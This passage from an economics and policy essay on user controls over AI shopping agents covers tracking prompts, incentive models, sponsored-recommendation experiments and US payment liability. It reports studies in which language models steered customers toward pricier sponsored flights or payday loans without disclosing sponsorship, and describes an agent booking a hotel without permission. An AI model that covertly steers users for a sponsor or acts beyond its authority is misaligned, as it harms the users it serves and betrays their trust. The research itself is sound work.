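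Most people refused tracking. Flurry, an analytics company, found that about 4% of US users and 12% of users worldwide allowed it in the first weeks. Two other measurement companies, Adjust and AppsFlyer, later reported figures from about a third to nearly a half. The estimates differ partly because the companies counted different groups of users and apps.

The effects were large. Meta's finance chief, Dave Wehner, told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year. Aridor, Che and colleagues found that online retailers that relied heavily on Meta's advertising lost revenue, and that smaller firms suffered most. The people who tapped the button could not see some of the benefits. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023), Bian, Pagel and colleagues compared areas of the United States and found that, after the change, a 10% higher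 share of iPhone users was associated with about 3% fewer complaints about financial fraud.

The control had limits even on the iPhone. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the change. Apps could no longer read the identifier without permission, but they contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and some could still recognise a phone by combining other details about it. Apple could withhold an identifier that it generated itself, but it had much less power over what apps worked out on their own.

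Apple could afford this control because it makes most of its money from devices and services, and most of the lost advertising income belonged to other companies. The prompt does not affect search advertising, from which Apple earned a great deal. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to evidence in a US antitrust case. Apple also sells advertisements in its App Store. Branch, another measurement company, found that Apple's share of iPhone app downloads that came from advertisements rose from 17% to 58% in the year to October 2021, the Financial Times reported.

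Competition authorities objected that Apple had favoured itself. France's authority fined it €150 million in March 2025, accepting the aim of protecting privacy but finding the method neither necessary nor proportionate. Users had to confirm twice to allow tracking by another company but only once to refuse it, and for a time Apple did not ask for consent to its own data collection in the same way. Germany's authority preliminarily found in February 2025 that the strict rules applied to other companies but not to Apple. Italy's authority fined Apple about €98 million in December 2025. Apple has defended the prompt as a privacy protection and says that it does not track people across other companies' apps.

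If the same pattern holds for agents, controls over paid suggestions will come first from companies that earn little from them, such as phone makers or developers funded by subscriptions. Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, has the opposite incentive with its agent Muse. Phone makers would also find agents harder to police than apps. Apple controlled the advertising identifier, but an agent's developer ranks paid suggestions on its servers, which the phone's operating system cannot monitor.

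Competition did not lead Apple's main rival to adopt the same control either. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, began letting Android users delete their advertising identifier in late 2021 but left it on by default. People who wanted Apple's control could buy an iPhone, but few choose a phone for one privacy setting.

### Buyers reward the controls they can see

A shopper who compares two agents can tell whether each has a spending cap, but will find it much harder to tell whether an activity log omits some decisions or whether a seller paid for first place in the results. Economists use the term "credence quality", which Darby and Karni introduced in 1973, for a feature that buyers cannot judge even after using a product.

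Suppose the agent buys the sponsored headphones for $149 when a ranking that ignored payment would have led it to an equally good pair for $120. The shopper has overpaid by $29 but receives working headphones and sees no mistake. Even if 60% of customers would leave after an error, this shopper has no reason to. Unlike the approval prompt in the earlier example, a filter on paid suggestions would therefore cost the developer advertising income without preventing any departures.

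In the survey that Russell reports, 75% of shoppers said they would trust agents less if money from brands swayed their recommendations. But shoppers can act on this concern only if they know which agents are affected. By contrast, users can see on the screen all the controls that respondents to the DRCF called essential: approval before action, confirmation before purchase, spending limits and clear "off" switches.

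Reviewers and journalists can uncover some of what individuals miss. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for independent benchmarks of agents, along with justified worries that developers will tune their products to the tests. They also point out that transactions become harder to inspect when a shopper's agent deals directly with a seller's agent. A company with a famous brand has reason to fear exposure, but how much it fears exposure depends on how likely someone is to find out. CCIA acknowledges that many users cannot practically understand some risks, and argues that operators should manage them. Users who cannot understand a risk will struggle to reward the operator that manages it best.

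### Whose preferences set the level

Even if buyers could see every control, a developer might choose the wrong amount. A. Michael Spence showed why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A company that charges everyone the same price can raise it only by as much as an improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, the one closest to not buying, but society's gain depends on what the improvement is worth to all buyers.

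In symbols, let P(x, q) be the highest price at which the company can sell x units of quality q, and let P_q be the amount by which a little more quality raises that price. The company's gain in revenue from the extra quality, with sales held at x, is

x · P_q(x, q),

while the gain to everyone together, before costs, is

∫₀ˣ P_q(v, q) dv.

The company multiplies the marginal buyer's valuation of the improvement by the number of buyers, while the integral adds up each buyer's valuation. The two totals are equal only if the marginal buyer values the improvement as much as the average buyer does.

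Suppose a developer sells a subscription to 100 people at $20 a month. Sixty of them are committed users who would pay up to $25, and the other 40 are hesitant users who would pay no more than $20. A new control costs $2.50 per user per month to run. The table compares two cases that differ only in who values the control more.

| | Committed users value it more | Hesitant users value it more |
|---|---|---|
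| Value to each committed user | $4 | $1 |
| Value to each hesitant user | $1 | $4 |
| Highest price that keeps all 100 users | $21 | $24 |
| Change in developer's monthly profit | −$150 | +$150 |
| Value to all users minus running cost | +$30 | −$30 |

The developer leaves out a worthwhile control when committed users value it more than hesitant users do, and adds a control that costs more than it is worth when hesitant users value it more.

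It seems plausible that developers will supply too many of some controls and too few of others. People considering an agent for the first time tend to be wary, so a developer that wants to grow will favour prompts that reassure them, perhaps more than its regular users would like. Buyers differ a great deal in how wary they are. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers want AI help, not control* cites an Ipsos survey of 1,500 US adults in which 27% of the youngest adults would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, well above the share in most surveys of the general public. Detailed permissions or a yearly budget across all merchants matter most to people who already delegate a lot. They are likely to stay anyway, so the developer gains little by building these controls.

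The shortfall is more likely when an agent is free, because the developer cannot charge more for the value existing users get from a control. It gains only from the users that the control attracts or keeps. At the level of control that maximises the developer's profit, adding slightly more would barely reduce that profit but would benefit every existing user who valued it. Spence found the same tendency toward too little quality when a regulator fixes a company's price.

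Adjustable settings reduce the problem by letting users with different preferences choose different controls. Paid tiers also help because developers can charge committed users for the detailed controls they value, though people on the free version would go without. Competition from other agents gives developers another reason to satisfy existing users, as long as those users can switch without losing their saved preferences and account connections.

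## The case that developers will withhold controls that cost them revenue

A control can cost a developer more than it brings in. Chan and colleagues give the example of a social media setting that removes sensationalist posts, which would make a feed more useful but might lead people to scroll less and see fewer advertisements. The concern extends to the technical standards that agents share, because businesses that rely on advertising could favour communication protocols that make it hard for an agent to block advertisements from other agents. Chan and colleagues worry that if such businesses come to dominate, companies with other sources of income will struggle to enter the market.

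### The developer's choice in the worked example

In the worked example, the user was best off with 75 reviews a year, while the socially optimal number was 85. After allowing for the attention it takes, the q-th review is worth 1.50 − 0.02q dollars to the user. Suppose each review costs the developer 60 cents in lost commission, as the approval prompt did in the headphone example.

The developer also gains something from reviews, because users who benefit from them will pay a higher fee or stay longer. Let s be the share of the user's net gain that reaches the developer in this way. The developer adds reviews until its share of the gain no longer covers the lost commission:

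s(1.50 − 0.02q) = 0.60, which gives q = 75 − 30/s.

A developer that captures the whole gain offers 45 reviews, and one that captures half offers 15. Without a commission, the right-hand side is zero, and the developer offers 75 reviews whatever its share of the gain.

| Developer's position | Reviews offered | User's net gain, before any higher fee | Yearly loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commission | 75 | $56.25 | $1 |
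| Commission, captures the whole gain | 45 | $47.25 | $16 |
| Commission, captures half the gain | 15 | $20.25 | $49 |
| Commission, captures 40% or less | 0 | $0 | $72.25 |

Inattention lowers s, the share of the gain from prompts that the developer captures. Users who don't notice that a rival offers better prompts, or who never learn of a bad purchase that a prompt would have stopped, won't pay more for prompts or leave because prompts are missing. In this example, inattention alone does no damage, because a developer that earns no commission has no reason to cut reviews. A commission alone raises the loss from $1 to $16. When the developer earns a commission and captures only half the gain, the loss is $49, because the commission gives it a reason to cut reviews and inattention removes most of the penalty for doing so.

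The conflict of interest can also make users less attentive. A review is one of the few times users see what the agent is about to buy, so someone who reviews 15 purchases a year has fewer chances to spot a poor choice than someone who reviews 75. A developer that profits when users miss poor choices has little reason to build a clear activity log.

The 60-cent figure is probably too high, because it assumes that buyers who cancel buy nothing else through the agent. If half of them bought another product at the same price, the cost would be 30 cents, and the developer would offer 60 reviews if it captured the whole gain and 45 if it captured half.

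### When competition leaves a cost hidden

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) shows why a developer may not profit by advertising better controls to win a rival's neglected customers. In their model, companies sell a basic product with a costly extra, such as a printer and its ink. Some customers overlook the extra when they choose the product, while others foresee it and can avoid it with a little effort.

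In an example with invented numbers, a shopping agent costs $100 per user per year to run. Steering toward sponsors costs each user who is unaware of it $40 a year, all of which goes to the developer. Aware users avoid the steering by checking prices themselves, which takes effort worth $10. If three-quarters of users are unaware, the hidden income averages $30 per user, and competition pushes the annual fee down to $70.

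Suppose a developer whose agent does not steer users has to charge $100, while competitors whose agents do steer them charge $70. The developer runs a campaign that succeeds in teaching the competitors' customers about the steering. Those customers can now switch and pay $100, or stay, pay $70 and do $10 worth of checking. They stay because the total is only $80, so the developer has paid for the campaign and gained no customers.

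Let u be the share of users who are unaware, r the yearly hidden income from each of them, and e the effort that avoidance takes. The rival fails whenever

u × r > e.

In the example, 0.75 × $40 is $30, which is above $10. If only a fifth of users were unaware, the hidden income would average $8 per user and the fee would be $92. An aware user would then face a total of $102 and would choose the rival at $100.

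Competition in this model returns the hidden income to all users as a lower fee rather than eliminating it, but only unaware users pay for the reduction. They pay $110 in total for a service that costs $100 to run. Aware users, who are best placed to complain, pay $80 and therefore gain from the arrangement.

Steering by agents differs from the model in a way that helps the rival, because a sponsor pays the developer only part of what the user loses. If the developer receives $8 of the $40 the user loses, the average hidden income is $6, the fee is $94, and an aware user who still needs $10 worth of checking does better with the rival. But if checking takes only $2 worth of effort, the aware user's total is $96 and the rival fails again. The rival also has to convince people that it does not steer, which is hard for them to check.

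### Experiments on sponsored recommendations

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily AI models favour a sponsor. They had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which users do not normally see) suggested prioritising those airlines but did not require it. Each model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at almost twice the price.

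Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight in 64.1% of trials when customers' messages suggested wealth, against 48.6% for poorer customers. When customers could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one about a fifth of the time.

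In a second test, the customer asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Most models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. They made no false statements about either flight, but when they raised the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, the rate fell for many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often went above 90%.

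View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the models did what the company's instructions suggested, which is no evidence that any assistant on sale steers its users. It adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best one. Both points are fair. But developers write the instructions, and the experiment suggests they could steer users by adding a sentence or two, without retraining the model. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and later ones may respond differently.

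*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten models with public weights and two older OpenAI models. The ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The commission's small effect on the model gives users little protection, because the developer decides whether to write the instruction and responds to the commission when doing so.

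Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence, which was to add a short request to the customer's message asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% on the ten models and to zero on the other two. For GPT-4o, an instruction from the company to serve only the customer had lowered the rate only from 45% to 26%. The request worked partly because it ruled out the more expensive flight almost by definition. A customer choosing a hotel for its quality would have no rule that simple to give the model.

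From this result, Maier and colleagues expect informed users and price-comparison sites to limit what sponsors can extract, as they did with airfares. But by the logic of Gabaix and Laibson's model, when one sentence is enough to avoid the steering, users who know it have no reason to pay more for an agent that does not steer, and users who don't know it keep subsidizing the steering agent's lower price. Teaching the sentence to nearly everyone would solve the problem, though probably not for people under pressure. When a customer described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, the ten models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues doubt that such a borrower could compare lenders.

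In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. The share was 61.2% among those who talked to an AI model that recommended books and actively promoted the sponsored ones. Placing sponsored books first in the chat without promoting them had little effect.

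A "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand lowered the share of participants persuaded only to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. When Salvi and colleagues told the model to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7%, but only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias. Labels are the cheapest remedy for paid suggestions, and these results are fairly direct evidence that a label alone gives users little control.

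*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that its experiment gives weaker evidence of harm. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the model had persuaded were about as willing to keep theirs as anyone else. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by about five percentage points. The books were free, so the steering could not overcharge anyone, and because sponsorship was assigned at random, it mostly moved readers between titles of similar worth. By the standard set out earlier, much of that is a transfer between publishers. Steering users toward a flight at twice the price would cost them far more, and steering them toward a payday loan might cost them more still.

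Agents sometimes resist advertising on the sites they visit. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that shopping agents penalised products with a "Sponsored" tag but favoured those with a platform's endorsement. A platform could recover some of the lost influence by selling endorsements, or by learning which positions on the page agents prefer. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated the second possibility with one platform, six sellers and an agent that followed a fixed formula, with biases matching those measured in real models. When the platform learned by trial and error which rankings earned it the most, the value that consumers got from their purchases fell by 27.0%. When the sellers also learned to exploit the agent, it fell by 37.1%. Nobody had programmed either side to harm consumers, and a developer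 that tunes its agent for revenue could likewise end up steering users without anyone deciding to.

### What social media platforms did about feed controls

Chan and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that major social media companies had not provided fine-grained control over feeds. This was a little too strong even then, since Instagram had brought back an optional chronological feed in 2022 and YouTube has long had a "Not interested" button. Platforms have added more controls since. TikTok introduced sliders for the amount of content on broad topics in 2025, and later one for AI-generated videos. In December 2025 Instagram began letting users in the United States see and edit the topics behind their recommended videos.

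Some of these controls have little effect. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to record the recommendations YouTube made to more than 22,000 volunteers. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of the unwanted recommendations that followed, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. The newer topic controls have not yet been independently tested at that scale.

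Other controls work, and they cost the platform a great deal of revenue. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those who kept Facebook's usual feed spent 73% more time there than the average American user, compared with 37% more for those given the chronological feed. Less time means users see fewer advertisements. It may also mean that people found the chronological feed duller. That feed also showed them more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, so Meta could fairly say that its default suits many users better.

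European law required Meta to offer a feed that did not rely on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram put users who had chosen that feed back on the recommended one when they reopened the app, and ordered Meta to make the choice persist for users in the Netherlands. Meta had supplied the control, but in a form that few people would manage to keep using.

The pattern is subtler than the one Chan and colleagues described. Platforms readily supply topic sliders, which can make a feed more engaging, but they tend to supply weaker or less durable versions of controls that reduce viewing. Under pressure from privacy law, Meta has sold Europeans an ad-free subscription since late 2023. Charging for a control lets the company recover the revenue that the control removes, though people who cannot pay go without it. Agent developers could likewise charge for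 a filter on paid suggestions.

### In-app purchases without a password

The closest precedent for a missing approval prompt comes from app stores. From 2009, games on Apple's phones could sell extras such as virtual coins, at prices from 99 cents to $99.99. After a parent typed a password for one purchase, a child could keep buying for 15 minutes without it, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Apple did not tell parents this. One parent reported that a daughter had spent $2,600 in a game called Tap Pet Hotel. Apple kept 30% of each sale, so it earned money from every purchase that another password prompt would have stopped.

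In January 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to obtain informed consent before charging customers. Google, whose window lasted 30 minutes, agreed in September 2014 to refund at least $19 million. Amazon fought the FTC's July 2014 lawsuit and lost in federal court in April 2016. Both sides dropped their appeals a year later, allowing refunds on more than $70 million of charges.

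Amazon had a valuable reputation to protect when it launched in-app purchases in November 2011 without requiring a password. By December, according to the FTC, employees were describing the situation as a "near house on fire". In March 2012 Amazon began requiring a password, but only for charges above $20. A manager quoted in the FTC's complaint had reasoned that customers get upset more easily about a $99 charge than a $20 one. Amazon's 30% share of a $20 charge is $6, the same as the developer's commission on the headphones.

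Joshua Wright, an FTC commissioner, dissented from the settlement with Apple. He argued that complaints were tiny in number beside total sales, and that the 15-minute window without a password prompt spared everyone else from typing a password again and again. Approval prompts have to strike the same balance between preventing unwanted actions and taking up users' attention. But Wright's argument supports a window that parents know about, and the FTC objected that most of them did not. A sentence on the password screen explaining the window would have kept nearly all of the convenience.

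### How far reputation and repeat use restrain developers

Agents differ from games in ways that should help users. People may use the same agent every week for years, so a developer that offends a user risks losing years of income. A general assistant also has less reason than a shop to prefer one seller. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that an assistant that serves the buyer should be neutral between merchants, and recommends that brands wanting a salesperson build a separate agent and disclose its role.

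The worked example can account for repeat use by letting s exceed 1. If losing a disappointed user means losing several years of commissions, a dollar of benefit to the user could be worth more than a dollar to the developer. The developer offers 60 reviews at s = 2 and 65 at s = 3. As s rises further, the number approaches 75 but does not reach it as long as the developer earns a commission. Reputation can therefore remove most of the shortfall when users notice what they are missing.

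The precedents support this for large, visible harms. Parents found the charges on their bills and complained, newspapers covered the complaints, and both Apple and Amazon tightened their rules before the FTC acted. The companies fixed the worst cases but left smaller ones, and clear consent came only after several years and a regulator's intervention. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a similar course for control over personal data on smartphones. Early phones left that data largely open to app makers, and Apple and Google restricted access only after several scandals and FTC action.

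Reputation has done much less with feeds, probably because no single post costs anyone money. Paid suggestions are more like feeds than like a $99 charge. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, only 22.3% of the people whom the model openly pushed toward sponsored books reported noticing any bias, and most buyers will not be debriefed afterwards.

### The argument for a duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars and consumer groups conclude that users need both controls and a legal obligation on the developer. A duty of loyalty requires someone who acts for another person, such as a lawyer, to put that person's interests first. Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford University's AI policy institute, want to extend this duty to companies that build or deploy agents, beginning with finance and healthcare. They argue that disclosure helps little when users cannot see the options an agent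 rejected. They also expect lawsuits to achieve little, because steering is designed to be invisible and usually costs each person only a small sum.

The proposal would require a company to disclose referral fees and similar arrangements. The company could not steer users toward its own products or partners in ways that materially hurt them, and it could not use their data beyond the task without their consent. It would also need consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones. The duties on disclosure and steering would partly substitute for a filter on paid suggestions.

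Others share the diagnosis. In *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, Bartholomew and Becher worry more that shopping agents will be too good at influencing people than that they will fail. According to National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?*, Bartholomew proposes guardrails including independent audits, protection against self-dealing and an "off" switch. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents are well suited to "surveillance pricing", in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices. A Consumer Reports standard for AI financial products includes both a duty of loyalty and the consumer's right to oversee and override the AI, so its drafters evidently do not see one as a substitute for the other.

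Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, accept that self-dealing is a danger and cite Wu and colleagues' results as a sign of it, but they doubt that an agent can be loyal in the legal sense. Its conduct depends on the user and on the companies that trained the model, host it and wrote the system prompt, and liability cannot deter software that has nothing to lose. They add that an agent loyal only to its user could be dangerous, because it would ignore its provider's safety limits. They look instead to statutes that divide duties among companies, as the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does for financial advice.

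Genasci Smith and colleagues also place the duty on companies rather than on the software, so the two positions are closer than they look. Under either one, a court would need proof in the form of records showing how the developer ranked the options, and Cheong and colleagues point out that companies do not build today's systems to keep them.

Even a perfectly enforced duty of loyalty would leave oversight below the social optimum. In the worked example, a loyal developer would ignore its commission and offer 75 reviews, the best level for the user, while the social optimum is 85.

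## Harm to others and who pays for an agent's mistakes

Even a developer loyal to its users would supply less oversight than is socially optimal, because an agent's mistakes also harm merchants, banks, other account holders and the public, and competition for users gives the developer little reason to consider that harm. A hotel that refunds a mistaken booking may be left with an empty room. A friend whose messages are in the user's inbox has no say when the agent reads them.

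User controls protect other people mainly when the user would also object to the harmful action, and sometimes the user would approve it. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* cites a warning by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, that agents could move household money out of checking accounts that pay about 0.1% into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 would gain at least $320 a year. Most of that gain is a transfer from the bank, but many agents leaving one bank at the same time could start a run. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego raised this possibility at a hearing in November 2026. Approval prompts would not prevent the run, since each customer would have good reason to approve the transfer.

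### Two models of the shortfall

Catalini and colleagues model when a company stops checking what its agents do. The company hands a task to an agent when the agent costs less than a human worker. A human then checks the result only if

w × t / S < B,

where w is the checker's hourly wage, t is the time an error takes to show up, S is the checker's experience, and B is the most the company will spend on checking a task. Suppose w is $40 and S is 2. If errors in a grocery order show up within three minutes, checking it costs $1. If flaws in a supplier contract take ten hours to surface, checking it costs $200. With B at $50, the company checks the order but not the contract. With B at 50 cents, it checks neither.

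Catalini and colleagues treat B as fixed but note that liability and insurance rules would help determine it. If a company owes nothing for the harm its agents do, and has no other reason to check, B falls toward zero and the share of work that anyone checks falls with it. The agent is as cheap as before, so the company goes on using it. The model puts the resulting harm at

(1 − a)(1 − v)L,

where a measures how well the agents' actions match what people intended, v is the share of the agents' work that humans check, and L is the amount of work the agents do. With a at 0.9, v at 0.6 and L at 1,000 units, the harm is 40 units. If checking stops altogether, it rises to 100.

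The collapse depends on strong assumptions. B is the same for every task, so the company would spend no more on checking a $10,000 payment than a $10 one. The formula also treats checked work as harmless, although real reviewers miss things. It omits customers who would leave after a bad purchase, and they would keep B above zero even without liability law. The model therefore fits harm to outsiders better than harm to users, because outsiders are not customers who can leave.

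*Delegation Rights* reaches a milder conclusion in a different way. In its model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest in making the agent work inside the user's account, then bargain over the gains. Each receives its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds to the total gains across every order in which the three could join. If the user has a protected right to let an agent operate the account, the provider invests more than it would if the platform could veto the agent, but it still invests too little in safety (Proposition 2).

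The shortfall arises because harm reduces the total that the three parties share, and the provider receives only a third of that total, plus amounts that do not depend on the harm. If better safeguards would prevent $90 of harm, the provider would gain $30 and will not spend more than that. The paper assumes that harm falls with investment i along the curve ρ₀/(1 + ρ₁i), with steadily rising costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm is 120/(1 + i) dollars and investment costs 1.25i² dollars, ignoring the agent's other benefits. The combined payoff is highest at i = 3, where $30 of harm remains. A provider that counts only a third of the harm stops at about 1.9, which leaves $41.

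Two of the paper's assumptions affect how far to trust this result. The model uses a single number for both the agent's usefulness and its safety, so anything that encourages investment makes the agent safer, whereas a real provider could spend the money on speed. The model also includes all the harm in the sum that the three parties bargain over. But a merchant, or a friend whose messages leak, takes no part in that bargaining, and a provider would gain nothing from sparing them. The true shortfall could therefore be larger than two-thirds of the benefit of safety.

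The proposition holds only "absent perfectly offsetting transfers, liability rules, or certification requirements". The paper favours certification, under which a platform must admit agents that meet a safety standard and may refuse the rest.

### Charging the developer in the worked example

Suppose the law makes the developer pay for the harm to other people in the worked example. Each extra review now saves the developer 20 cents as well as bringing it a share s of the user's net gain. A developer with no commission adds reviews until

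s(1.50 − 0.02q) + 0.20 = 0, which gives q = 75 + 10/s.

A developer that captures the user's whole gain raises the number of reviews from 75 to 85, the socially optimal level. With a commission of 60 cents per skipped review, the formula becomes q = 75 − 20/s.

| Developer's position | Reviews without liability | Reviews with liability | Yearly loss without liability | Yearly loss with liability |
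|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commission, captures the whole gain | 75 | 85 | $1 | $0 |
| No commission, captures half the gain | 75 | 95 | $1 | $1 |
| Commission, captures the whole gain | 45 | 55 | $16 | $9 |
| Commission, captures half the gain | 15 | 35 | $49 | $25 |

Liability helps most where the developer has a conflict of interest, even though it covers only harm to outsiders. As the second row shows, it can also lead to too many reviews. A developer that captures half the user's gain gives only half weight to the user's annoyance at extra prompts but pays in full for harm to outsiders, so it asks for 95 reviews, which is as far above the best level as 75 was below it.

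The law could instead make the user pay the 20 cents. The user's own best level would then be 85, and a developer with no commission would offer 85 whatever share of the gain it captured. This works only if users know about the charge and can tell which agents make fewer mistakes. Otherwise they will not reward the better agent, and the developer will have no reason to change anything.

### Who pays under current US law

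In the United States, how much of the loss a consumer bears depends mostly on the kind of card. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, the customer loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days, and at most $500 if they report it later. The limit disappears only if the customer fails to report the theft within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, and then only for transfers made after those 60 days. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, neither the customer's carelessness nor a contract with the bank can raise these limits.

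A customer may lose more money when an agent oversteps than when a thief makes the transfer. According to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the transfers. A thief's $300 transfer might therefore cost the customer $50, while an agent's mistaken $300 transfer would cost $300. The commentary's examples of such a person are a family member and a co-worker, and the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, although its developer is an organisation. A law-firm alert on Mondaq nonetheless treats the customer's liability as largely settled. Liability is less clear when an attacker hijacks the agent with hidden text. Transfers by someone who obtained the card through fraud count as unauthorised,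 but this attacker never holds the card.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, has a similar rule on people who exceed their permission. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot charge certain fuel purchases to its card, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The appeals court held the company liable because fuel sellers could reasonably have believed that the pilot had permission.

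Credit card users have another remedy, however. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, they can raise against the card issuer any claim they have against the merchant. They can also dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The issuer then usually recovers the money from the merchant through a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that merchants can resist a chargeback by proving that the cardholder authorised the payment, but it is unclear what would prove this when an agent placed the order. Merchants with many chargebacks also risk fines or the loss of their card processing, so even disputes that users bring in bad faith cost them something.

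Businesses have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs wire transfers and commercial payment orders. A bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure, such as a code. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour the payment even if nobody authorised it. A company can therefore be bound by payments that an agent makes with its code.

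None of these rules makes the developer pay. A user could sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority, but according to the Mondaq alert, such cases are likely to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* describes how each party can disclaim responsibility for the loss. The merchant filled an order that looked valid, the payment company approved a charge through a proper channel, the platform can point to the settings the user chose, and the user never meant to buy that item.

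### What banks and card networks have added

Banks have been using contract terms to shift more of the loss onto customers. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase announced terms that treat everything an agent does in an account as authorised by the customer who let it in. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors "there's a liability transfer", according to More, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. Citibank, PNC and Citizens followed in November. Citibank's change does not apply to its own AI tools, so its customers take on the extra risk only if they use another company's agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Wells Fargo may treat a request from an outside AI tool as if it came directly from the customer, according to its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*.

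These terms change little for an agent's own mistakes, because Regulation E already puts the loss on the customer. They matter more when an attacker breaks into the agent. Citibank holds customers responsible even then, but if a court classed such a transfer as unauthorised, the federal limits on customer liability would override the contract.

The card networks have instead placed requirements on developers. Visa requires any company that lets users buy through agents to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records of each transaction. Mastercard's Agent Pay program also requires registration, and it ties each payment token to a particular agent. The networks can fine companies that break their rules, which gives developers a reason to build spending limits and activity logs whether or not users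 ask for them. But these rules, like AP2's limits, do not cover paid suggestions, and a fine does not necessarily compensate the person who lost money.

### A hotel booking that nobody approved

Ilan Zerbib, founder of the startup Sapiom, asked his agent to help find a nice hotel for a trip to Tokyo. It booked three nights at a luxury property without his permission, according to Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents*. The article does not give the price or payment method, so suppose the booking cost $1,800 and the hotel refused to cancel it.

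| How he paid | Who probably loses the $1,800 | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card | Zerbib | He never gave the agent the card, or he told the bank to stop its payments before the booking |
| Credit card | The hotel, if he disputes the charge | The hotel proves that he authorised the booking |
| Transfer from a company account | His company | The bank failed to follow the agreed security procedure |

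The developer does not appear in the second column. If it earned a 4% commission, it would make $72 from the booking and lose at most that $72 through a refund. An approval prompt would have taken a few seconds and prevented the whole dispute. A $2,000 spending cap would not have helped, because the booking cost less than that. The user needed a permission that lets an agent look without buying, which Browserbase, a provider of web browsers for agents, is building.

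Most of the $1,800 is a transfer between Zerbib and the hotel. Society loses only the time that he, the hotel and the bank spend on the dispute, and the value of any room left empty that another guest would have wanted. But the developer's incentive to add the prompt still depends on who must pay the full $1,800.

### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

Banks faced a similar choice with cash machines. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by the Cambridge computer security researcher Ross Anderson, compares how it was handled in the United States and Britain. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. British banks maintained that their systems could not be at fault, and told customers who reported "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying, mistaken or careless.

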